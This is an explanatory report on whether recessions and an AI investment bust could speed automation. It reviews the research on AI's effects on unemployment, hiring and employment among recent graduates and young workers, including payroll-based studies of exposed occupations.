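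Reorganising work disrupts less output in a recession, when some workers have less to do. Suppose an insurer needs two weeks to reorganise 100 claims clerks around new software. In a busy year, it loses two weeks of work from all of them. In a slump, 30 of the clerks have little to do, so it loses the work of only the other 70. Managers also watch costs more closely when they can't grow the business, and they find it easier to justify dismissals they would have avoided in a good year.

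Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel built a mathematical model of this idea in a 2018 NBER working paper. Firms in the model choose when to switch to a technology that needs skilled workers, and workers choose when to retrain. Both make these changes mostly in downturns, when they give up the least output or pay. With its parameters set to fit US data, the model reproduced both the long decline of routine jobs and their sharp fall after 2007. The explanation is therefore consistent with what happened, but other explanations could fit the same data.

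### The American evidence

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu used US household surveys to track the share of Americans employed in routine jobs such as assembly, bookkeeping and filing, which follow set steps. Their main finding, as reported by NPR, is that 88 percent of the decline in that share between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before or after them. The three recessions lasted 34 months in total. Even with a full year added before and after each, they would cover less than a third of the period.

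Routine jobs also fell in recessions before 1990, but they came back afterward. After later recessions they did not come back, and Jaimovich and Siu argue that this explains America's "jobless recoveries", in which output recovers and employment lags. US employment used to grow by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a recession ended, but since 1990 it has grown by just under 1 percent.

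Hershbein and Kahn (the same Lisa Kahn) studied what employers wanted when they started hiring again after the 2007–09 recession. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, which Burning Glass had collected from some 40,000 job boards and company websites. They measured how each city's advertisements had changed since 2007, and compared cities the recession hit hard with cities it hit less.

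In the hard-hit cities, job advertisements became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer and analytical skills. Most of the increase remained at the end of 2015, when local job markets had largely recovered. Employers in those cities had also bought more personal computers, and the firms that invested more were more likely to raise their requirements.

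Routine factory jobs in the hard-hit cities disappeared permanently. Routine clerical, administrative and sales jobs mostly survived, with higher requirements and slightly better pay. Today's AI is aimed mainly at this second group. If the same pattern holds, employers would keep many of their office jobs but fill them with more experienced people. That would be better for experienced clerks than mass dismissal, but it would do little to help people looking for their first job.

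Automation could also slow the usual recovery from a bad start. An unlucky graduate usually catches up by moving to a better firm when hiring resumes. That move gets harder if the firm now requires three years of relevant experience and the graduate has spent those years working in a café. None of these studies tested this link directly.

### Objections to this research

The simplest alternative explanation for Hershbein and Kahn's result is that employers were being choosy, since a firm with ten applicants for every job can ask for a degree it doesn't need. Hershbein and Kahn's answer is that the requirements stayed high after the surplus of applicants had gone, and that the firms that raised them also invested more, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, which summarizes an earlier version of their paper. This is good evidence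 that choosiness doesn't explain everything, but Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance, who studied the same trend, attributed about a third of the increase in requirements to choosiness.

The Burning Glass data also include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so Hershbein and Kahn can't say when during the slump employers changed their requirements. The advertisements show only what employers asked for, and the people they hired may not have met those requirements.

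The 88 percent figure has a different weakness, because it shows when routine jobs disappeared but not why. US manufacturers cut about 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2003, when imports from China were growing fast, and these statistics don't distinguish factory jobs that moved abroad from those that machines took over. The figure also rests on only three recessions. It leaves out the 2020 recession, after which US employment returned to its earlier level in a little over two years, compared with more than six after the recession that began in 2007.

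Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, made the most damaging criticism. Other rich countries bought the same computers and robots and also lost middle-skill jobs, so if technology caused jobless recoveries, they should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, industry by industry. After 1985, output recovered more slowly than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, and industries with a lot of routine work did no worse than others. The same test on the United States alone produced Jaimovich and Siu's pattern.

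So something about the United States matters. Graetz and Michaels mention two candidates from other research, the weakening of unions and the extension of unemployment benefits in recessions. American employers can also dismiss people more easily than most European ones. If easier dismissal is the reason, an AI bust might speed up automation in the United States but not in Germany. Their test does have one exception, which is that employment in industries that used a lot of computing also grew more slowly outside the United States in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

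### The "double whammy"

In an October 2026 article for NPR, Greg Rosalsky combined this research with the fear of a bust in a scenario he calls "the AI double whammy". A price war between AI companies, of the kind Benedict Evans warns of, would ruin their investors, and a recession would follow. Employers short of revenue would then use the cheap technology to replace staff.

He presents this as a possibility and admits that firms might have less to spend on AI in a downturn and that AI might help workers more than it replaces them.

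An AI bust could hurt new workers through both recession and automation only if AI does the work well but its makers still can't profit from it. If investors give up on AI because it can't do the work, making it cheaper won't lead employers to replace anyone with it.

An AI bust could plausibly keep AI cheap for a few years before prices rise. Some AI companies sell below cost while investors cover the losses, and if several of them failed, the survivors could raise prices. But bankruptcies also lower costs. Suppose a data centre has $100 million of chips that last five years and costs $10 million a year to run. Its owner needs $30 million a year to break even, ignoring interest. A buyer who gets the chips for $30 million in a bankruptcy sale needs only $16 million a year, and can charge about half as much. Prices could stay low until the chips wear out, when someone has to pay full price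 for new ones.

The price of AI may matter less than Rosalsky's argument suggests. If AI costs an employer $5,000 a year and does the work of someone paid $60,000, halving the price saves another $2,500, which is unlikely to change the employer's decision to use it. Cheaper AI matters mainly where computing costs nearly as much as the worker. Elsewhere, employers hold back because they don't trust the results or haven't reorganised the work, and a lower price solves neither problem.

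Many employers would cut spending on new technology in a recession. *Do Recessions Slow Technology Growth?* (Elfsbacka-Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt, 2024) used a survey of more than 5,000 German firms to compare their planned and actual spending in 2020 on research and on adopting existing technology. Between a fifth and a quarter of firms had cut each kind of spending, and those that did cut it by about two-thirds on average. Spending on adoption fell more than spending on research because firms can change adoption budgets more easily. Firms made cuts mainly because demand for their products fell. Graetz and Michaels also found that the use of computing equipment falls in slumps.

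This seems to contradict Hershbein and Kahn, who found more investment where the recession was worse, but the timing may explain the difference. The German survey covers the year of the slump, while their American data on job advertisements resume in 2010, after the recession had ended. Firms may cut technology budgets first, then reorganise around new tools when they can afford them. In that case new workers would be hurt twice, by a hiring freeze during the recession and by fewer beginners' jobs in the recovery.

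AI could also spread faster than earlier technologies because employers can rent it by the month. Robots and computers required money up front, which firms lack in a slump. Firms would still have to pay to redesign the work and check the output, and those in trouble may put that off.

An AI bust would probably leave developers with less money to train new models, so progress would slow. Existing models would keep working, and employers are still learning to use them, so it could take years for slower progress to make much difference to hiring.

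**Would the recession be deep enough?** Hershbein and Kahn found larger changes where the slump was worse, so a bust as mild as the one Furman describes should produce little extra automation. But the 2001 recession was also mild, and routine jobs did not come back after it. It was the last recession to follow a technology bust, which makes it the closest precedent for Rosalsky's argument.

Rosalsky suggests that unemployment insurance and similar policies could limit the damage, and mentions Bill Gates's proposal to tax AI and robots. Unemployment insurance would do little for people starting out, because it usually requires a record of recent work, and new workers have too short a record or none. Schwandt and von Wachter found that Americans who started work in bad years were more likely to receive food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but no more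 likely to receive unemployment benefits.

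## Has unemployment risen, overall or among recent graduates?

US unemployment is slightly higher than it was when ChatGPT appeared, though it has fallen during 2026. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers as a whole and now have higher unemployment, but they lost their advantage before employers had generative AI. Most researchers who have looked for an effect of AI on unemployment, layoffs and job advertisements have found none distinguishable from chance, though their tests could easily miss a moderate effect on beginners.

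### All workers

In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and 6.9 million people were looking for work, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects the official BLS figures. The rate was 3.6 percent in November 2022. Even if AI had caused the whole rise, it would have put only about 700,000 people out of work.

Job growth looks weaker. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The BLS also lowered its earlier counts for September and October by a total of 78,000. After those revisions, job gains averaged 47,000 a month from September through November. The monthly count has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so November's loss could easily have been a small gain.

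Economists disagree about why unemployment fell in a month without job growth. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong", thinks employers can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one has one. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) also reports that hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers competing for scarce workers would normally raise pay faster than that.

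The other explanation is that people have stopped looking for work. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Some of those people retired or left the country. Even if all of them still wanted work, counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate only to about 4.6 percent.

The overall unemployment rate is a poor guide to what is happening to beginners, because people aged 22 to 25 make up only roughly 8 percent of the labour force. If AI put an extra 3 in every 100 of them out of work, the overall rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Dallas Fed, 2026) found that employment had fallen more in exposed occupations only among younger workers, and concluded that AI's effect on total unemployment was slight. *Artificial Intelligence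 and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that the chances of finding or switching jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure than for others since language models arrived.

### Recent graduates

The best long record of how recent graduates fare in the job market is the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, a quarterly series on people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. It tracks unemployment as well as underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.2 percent were unemployed, the lowest rate in more than a year, and 42.5 percent were underemployed, according to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

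The table compares these figures with earlier ones. The 2016 figures come from CU Times' *Jobless rate for college grads falls to lowest level since recession* (2017), and the early 2026 figures come from Olson's *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (2026).

| Period | Unemployed graduates | Unemployment, all workers | Underemployed graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
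| Late 2016 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 43.5% |
| End of 2023 | 4.8% | about 3.8% | 40.3% |
| Early 2026 | 5.6% | 4.2% | about 41% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 4.1% (October) | 42.5% |

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers overall, especially in bad times. In mid-2010 about 7 percent of them were unemployed, compared with nearly 10 percent of all workers, because the recession had hit construction and manufacturing hardest. Olson, a data scientist, calculates from 12-month averages that the graduate rate rose above the overall rate in February 2019.

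The unemployment rate for recent graduates stayed close to the general rate from about 2019 to 2022 and then rose above it, so the date they diverged is only approximate. In March 2019 the graduate rate was 3.6 percent and the general rate was 3.8 percent, and the two were still nearly identical in 2022 (Zahn, 2026, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*). By early 2026 the graduate rate was 1.4 points higher, the widest gap since the series began in 1990.

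AI therefore can't explain why graduates lost their advantage. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI as late as September 2023. But most of today's gap opened after ChatGPT came out, so AI could explain part of it.

The gap has since narrowed to about 1.1 points, in a year when AI improved a lot. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. Underemployment rose at the same time, so some graduates may have found work by settling for jobs that don't require a degree.

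Young people without degrees still have a higher unemployment rate than graduates, at 7.2 percent in early 2026. In 2006 their rate was 3.8 points above that of graduates. By 2019 the difference was down to 2.4 points, and in early 2025 it was 1.9, according to InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, so most of the narrowing also came before generative AI.

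Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is therefore unlikely to be the cause, since young workers without degrees are much less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. But some exposed jobs, such as call-centre work, employ many people without degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations was concentrated among those without a degree.

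### Fairlie and Wu on the summer of 2026

If AI had begun to keep graduates out of work, the class of 2026 should have been affected most. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had warned that the class could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked in September, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying.

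Most students finish in May or June, and many start looking for work at the same time. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. Because this rise happens every year, Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it.

The unemployment rate among recent college graduates was 7.3 percent, up from 6.3 percent in summer 2022 but below the 7.8 percent of summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fink's warning had not come true. The rate is higher than the New York Fed's 5.2 percent mainly because Fairlie and Wu looked at younger graduates and at the worst months of the year for unemployment.

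A bad economy can also raise graduate unemployment, so Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with two other groups. College graduates aged 30 to 49 have the same kind of education but more experience. People aged 22 to 25 without a degree have as little experience but usually do different work. If AI were taking beginners' office jobs, unemployment should have risen faster among recent graduates than in either group. They found no statistically significant difference in either comparison. The second comparison would understate AI's effect if AI also took jobs from young people without degrees.

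They then also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home, which suggests a rival explanation.

The weakest part of the design is its choice of comparison years. ChatGPT was already in use in the summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so if AI had raised graduate unemployment by 2024, the summer of 2026 would look normal by comparison. Only summer 2022 came before ChatGPT, and the 2026 rate was a full percentage point higher. But employers were hiring unusually fast in 2022, which makes it an unusually favorable year to compare against. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the choice is difficult and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

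### What the sample can rule out

Few of the 60,000 homes in the household survey contain a recent graduate, and each home stays in the survey for four months in a row, so a summer's interviews probably reach about 2,000 different graduates who are working or looking for work. This rough estimate is enough to show how precise the result can be.

The standard error of a percentage measures how much it varies by chance from one sample to the next. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the sample size. For a rate of 7.3 percent in a sample of 2,000, it is about 0.6 points. The true rate is very likely within two standard errors, so it was probably between about 6.1 and 8.5 percent. When comparing two summers, both figures are uncertain, so only a difference of about 1.6 points or more could be reliably distinguished from chance.

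The survey can therefore rule out a jump in the unemployment rate to 10 percent or more, which a sudden collapse in graduate hiring might have caused, but not a rise of 1 point since 2022. A 1-point rise would be 40,000 of the about 4 million such graduates in the labour force, too few to show up in the survey.

### Workers in exposed occupations

Since 2022, unemployment has risen no more among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), divides workers into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed.

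This comparison leaves out people who have never worked, which matters a lot for beginners. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has applied for 200 programming posts and never got one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* is less reassuring. It finds that unemployment among college graduates in the more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points (standard error 0.20), which is unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter test found a rise of 0.42 points (standard error 0.23), which is weaker evidence. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in those occupations also rose, so more graduates were losing jobs there even as employers hired more.

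Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked for signs that AI had changed the mix of occupations. In October 2025 they published an estimate of the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of November 2022. For example, if a group of 50 clerks, 30 nurses and 20 builders became 46 clerks, 33 nurses and 21 builders, four of the 100 workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The mix would therefore have changed by 4 percent.

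One study compared how the mix of jobs has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived. The mix had shifted only about 1 percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and some of the shift began before ChatGPT. The study found no visible disruption from AI across the labour market. The difference between the jobs held by the youngest graduates and those held by slightly older ones had grown a little, which could be an effect of AI or of slow hiring.

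This measure would also miss the change people fear most. If a software company hires experienced programmers instead of beginners, the number of programmers and the mix of occupations stay the same. The results are also more than a year old.

### Job advertisements and layoffs

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), Fed economists Liu and Webber tested whether employers advertise fewer jobs after adopting AI. They used online job advertisements collected by Lightcast, covering September 2023 to November 2025.

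The researchers measured AI adoption in two ways. For 72 industries, they used the share of businesses that reported using AI in a large Census Bureau survey. For about a million individual firms, they used the share of earlier job advertisements that called for AI or machine-learning skills. They then checked whether higher adoption was followed by a change in job advertisements 1, 3, 6 or 12 months later, after allowing for national ups and downs and lasting differences between firms.

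The firm-level results were very close to zero. At the average level of adoption, firms advertised an estimated 0.04 to 0.13 percent more jobs over the first six months, and the effect had vanished after a year. The industry results were mostly positive but much less precise. At the 10 percent adoption rate of the time, for example, the six-month estimate is compatible with a change in job advertisements from a 4 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

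The firm-level test is precise but probably measures the wrong firms, because companies that advertise for machine-learning skills are often building AI. An insurer that buys a chatbot and stops hiring junior claims staff may never mention AI in an advertisement, so the test would count it as a non-adopter. Growing companies may also adopt new tools sooner, which would hide job losses. Liu and Webber don't claim that AI increased hiring. They also counted all advertisements together and acknowledge that a rise in some occupations could hide a fall in others.

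Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, examined job advertisements and job losses. They scored about 85 groups of occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and used a survey of 25,000 workers to predict each group's rate of AI use from its score. They compared occupations with high and low predicted use, before and after ChatGPT's release.

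For every extra 10 points of predicted AI use, job advertisements fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations (standard error 2.7). About 1.1 percent of workers moved from a job into unemployment each month, and that share rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12). Both changes are in the direction people fear, but neither is statistically significant. By contrast, the average worker in the survey thought there was a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years.

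Hartley and colleagues say their data rule out a fall in job advertisements of more than about 8 percent, or a rise in monthly job losses of more than about 0.37 points. That excludes mass displacement, but a rise of 0.37 points from 1.1 percent would mean a third more people losing their jobs each month, a serious problem for the occupations concerned. The advertisement data end in February 2025, and neither test separates beginners from experienced staff.

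One of their checks gave a different answer. When they replaced their exposure score with one from the AI company Anthropic, which draws largely on how people use AI, advertisements fell by 11 percent for every 10 points of predicted use, a highly significant result. They distrust this result because struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, in which case the weak demand would have come first. The objection is fair, but a score based largely on real use may also be better at identifying the jobs that AI has changed, so the question remains open.

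### How beginners' jobs can disappear without raising unemployment

When employers cut entry-level hiring, few of the people who miss out stay unemployed for long. Suppose 93 of 100 recent graduates have jobs and the other 7 are looking, so the unemployment rate is 7 percent. Thirty of the jobs are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and employers then cut six of them, or a fifth. That is close to the 19 percent gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in payroll records for young workers.

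Of the six graduates who lose out, three take jobs that don't need a degree, one goes back to university, one stops looking and one keeps searching. Now 90 graduates have jobs and 8 are looking, so the unemployment rate is 8 out of 98, or 8.2 percent. That rise of 1.2 points is too small for the household survey to detect reliably between two summers.

The three graduates who take other jobs would appear in the underemployment rate, which rose from 40.3 percent at the end of 2023 to 42.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That fits the example, but underemployment was even higher in late 2016, so a rise of this size could have happened without AI. The New York Fed also cautions that the jobs underemployed graduates hold are not always badly paid or unskilled.

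The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, criticises the debate for relying on it. So far, though, there is little sign that AI has caused many graduates to give up. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure, which includes people who have stopped looking but still want a job, did not rise significantly. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* used five measures of AI exposure to check whether workers were leaving the labour force and found no clear disruption.

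Fairlie and Wu exclude students, so graduates who return to university are missing from both their official unemployment rate and their wider one.

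## What do payroll records show about young workers?

Payroll records cover millions of workers, so they can show changes in young people's jobs that the household survey is too small to detect. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, published a new version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they first released a year earlier. Miners used to take canaries underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before people did. The study reports six facts about American jobs between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026:

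1. There is no sign of AI destroying jobs across the whole economy.
2. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened steadily since mid-2025.
4. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Departures have not risen.
5. The losses are in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Where they use it as a helper, employment is flat or rising.
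6. Base pay has hardly changed.

The economists present these findings as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. This is partly because the gap roughly halves when they account for education and because exposed and less exposed jobs had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT.

### Where the records come from

ADP runs the payroll for American employers with more than 26 million workers in total, about one in six in the country. Its records include each worker's employer, job title, year of birth and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because otherwise employment would seem to jump whenever ADP won a large customer. They also left out part-time staff and people aged 70 or over, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

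ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standard job titles to the government's list of occupations, so economists can follow a group such as customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 from month to month.

### How the study ranks occupations

The ranking uses scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in a job. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need extra software.

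Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. The groups have about the same number of occupations but very different numbers of workers. The shares below come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a very similar ADP sample.

| Group | Some of its larger occupations | Share of jobs in the sample, November 2022 |
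|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | Hotel cleaners, forklift drivers, home health aides, plumbers | 6.4% |
| Second | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards, cashiers | 13.7% |
| Third | Registered nurses, truck drivers, schoolteachers | 13.9% |
| Fourth | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| Most exposed fifth | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists | 38.3% |

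For the headline figure, "exposed" means the last two groups, which hold two-thirds of the jobs in the sample. Chief executives are in the most exposed fifth because much of their work is reading and writing, so a high exposure ranking doesn't mean that employers want fewer people in the job. The exact ranking matters little, since employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still falls by 10 to 13 percent under five other published measures of exposure.

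### The 19 percent gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in occupations exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. If each group started with 100 jobs, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, leaving the exposed group about 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace. About half of that shortfall comes from lost jobs and the rest from missed growth.

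The number of young workers can fall without any dismissals, because people leave the age group as they get older. The 19 percent figure therefore does not show that employers dismissed 19 percent of young workers. Suppose a bank had 100 tellers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. By June 2026 about 90 of them had turned 26 and were no longer counted, whether or not they still worked at the bank. The bank had to recruit 90 new young tellers to keep the number at 100. If it recruited 79, it now has 89, an 11 percent fall, and it may not have dismissed anyone.

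The ratio also counts some people twice, because a worker who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Suppose 57 of 100 young workers have exposed jobs and 43 have less exposed ones, and three of them become care aides instead of office clerks. Exposed employment falls from 57 to 54, and the rest rises from 43 to 46. The gap is now 11 percent, even though all 100 people still have jobs. Some of the growth in less exposed jobs may have come from such moves.

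Such moves can't account for the whole gap, though, because total employment of young workers stagnated. Exposed jobs made up about 57 percent of the age group's employment in November 2022, so an 11 percent fall in them cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other jobs offset a little over 4 percentage points of that, leaving the total 1.9 percent lower. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among people aged 35 to 40.

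The loss is a small share of all jobs. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations, so young workers in exposed occupations held about 4.2 percent of all jobs. An 11 percent fall in their employment is a little under 0.5 percent of all jobs, or roughly 21,000 jobs in a sample of 4.6 million workers. Including growth that failed to happen, the shortfall is about 41,000 jobs, or 0.9 percent.

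This is why the study's first two facts are compatible. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth.

By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. If demand for accountants or call-centre staff had collapsed altogether, employment of experienced workers should have fallen too. The losses among young workers are also spread over many occupations. Their employment rose in about 60 percent of occupations in the least exposed fifth, but in only about 30 percent of those in the most exposed fifth.

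The declines are also spread across the country, though unevenly. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The economists also grouped states by how much people there use Anthropic's AI model Claude, relative to the size of the labour force. The fall was about 19 percent in the states that use it most and smallest in those that use it least. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but a slump in technology hiring might too, if technology companies are more common in states that use a lot of AI.

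### Why earlier versions said 13 and 16 percent

The first version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, using data up to July. The November 2025 version raised the figure to 16 percent, using data up to September. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. If a struggling retailer cuts a tenth of its young staff in every job, for example, the model shows no gap between its accounts clerks and its warehouse workers.

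The 19 percent figure is a simple ratio with no such adjustment, so it does not form a series with the 13 and 16 percent figures. Measured the same way, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by 4 percentage points over the next eleven months.

The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth has since weakened. The August 2026 appendix gives the original estimate as 11.7 log points (a unit close to a percent), slightly below the 13 percent headline. After making that estimate, the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in many missing titles. With the same model and rules for choosing firms, data up to June 2026 give an estimate of 5.3 log points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 and remains statistically significant. If the economists include more small firms, the estimates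 are about 7 for the most exposed fifth and 11 for the second, and both are significant.

Within firms, young workers in exposed jobs still seem to be losing ground, but by less than 19 percent and with much more uncertainty. Part of the headline gap probably comes from differences between firms, since companies with many exposed jobs may be hiring fewer young people for every kind of job. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how well the results apply outside the sample.

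### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford researchers and ADP now update the main results every month on a public web page, the Canaries Dashboard. *Fortune* introduced Lichtenberg's (2026) article about the project, *'It's not going away'*, with the claim that "AI is eating entry-level work", which goes further than the economists do.

The dashboard gives annual growth rates instead of a gap. From ChatGPT's release to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 3.8 percent a year, or about 12 percent over the 41 months, while in the least exposed fifth it grew by 2.0 percent a year. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

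Employment fell sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives, and in customer service the decline extended to people aged 26 to 30. In both occupations, employment of workers over 35 grew. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment trends differed little by age. Among home health aides, employment grew most for the youngest workers. Across all occupations, the researchers also see faint signs of the same pattern among people up to age 34.

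According to a 22 July 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, about 65 percent of young women worked in exposed occupations, compared with about 51 percent of young men, largely because more women have clerical and customer service jobs. The table shows how employment changed for both groups over the latest year.

| Change over the latest year, ages 22–25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
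| Most exposed fifth | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed fifth | −3.6% | +1.1% |

Among men, employment in the most exposed jobs did 4.2 points worse than in the least exposed. Among women the difference was only 1.8 points, because their employment also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must be reducing young women's employment at these firms, but the figures don't show what it is.

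The lab warns that the dashboard tracks a correlation. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably produced the declines before 2024.

### Fewer hires

To find out whether the gap comes from hiring or from separations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from one. They divided each twelve-month total by the number of workers in the group a year earlier. A group that started the year with 1,000 workers and had 300 hires and 280 separations would have a hiring rate of 30 percent and a separation rate of 28 percent.

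Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure, as they would in a low-hire, low-fire market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of jobs as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, separations should have risen in exposed jobs, or at least fallen less. But a gap in hiring between the two groups did open after 2022.

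A general hiring freeze could produce part of this pattern even without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while a care aide may start at 18 and have four years in the job by 22. When all employers hire less, the number of 23-year-old accountants falls faster than the number of 23-year-old care aides.

The economists reply that they find a similar gap in exposed jobs that don't require a degree, such as much of customer service, and among workers aged 18 to 21, although that group is smaller and its numbers vary more. These checks make it unlikely that the age at which people start work explains the whole gap. But a fall in hiring doesn't always mean that employers want fewer workers, because there are fewer jobs to fill when fewer people quit.

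### Replacing and assisting

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their data on how people use AI from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic sorts millions of conversations with Claude by the occupation whose tasks they resemble and the kind of help the user wanted.

Some uses of Claude replace the worker's effort, such as when a user asks it to put a document into a standard format and takes the result, or pastes in one error message after another until a program runs. Other uses assist the worker. For example, a user might work through several drafts of a marketing plan with Claude, ask it to explain a difficult idea, or have it check a database query the user wrote. The occupations with the highest share of replacing uses include accountants and receptionists, while those with the highest share of assisting uses include registered nurses and chief executives.

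Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the highest share of replacing uses, but not in those with the highest share of assisting uses, which were among the fastest growing. Since an occupation can score high on both, the economists also estimated the two effects together, along with total use of Claude. The table gives the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 for an occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average on each score.

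| Age | More replacing uses | More assisting uses |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

In these figures, only the two largest losses and the gain for people in their forties are clearly distinguishable from chance. The economists repeated the calculation with newer data on Claude's use, which include businesses that connect it to their own software. The loss for the youngest workers was then 8.4 percent, and the gain for people over 50 was also clearly distinguishable from chance.

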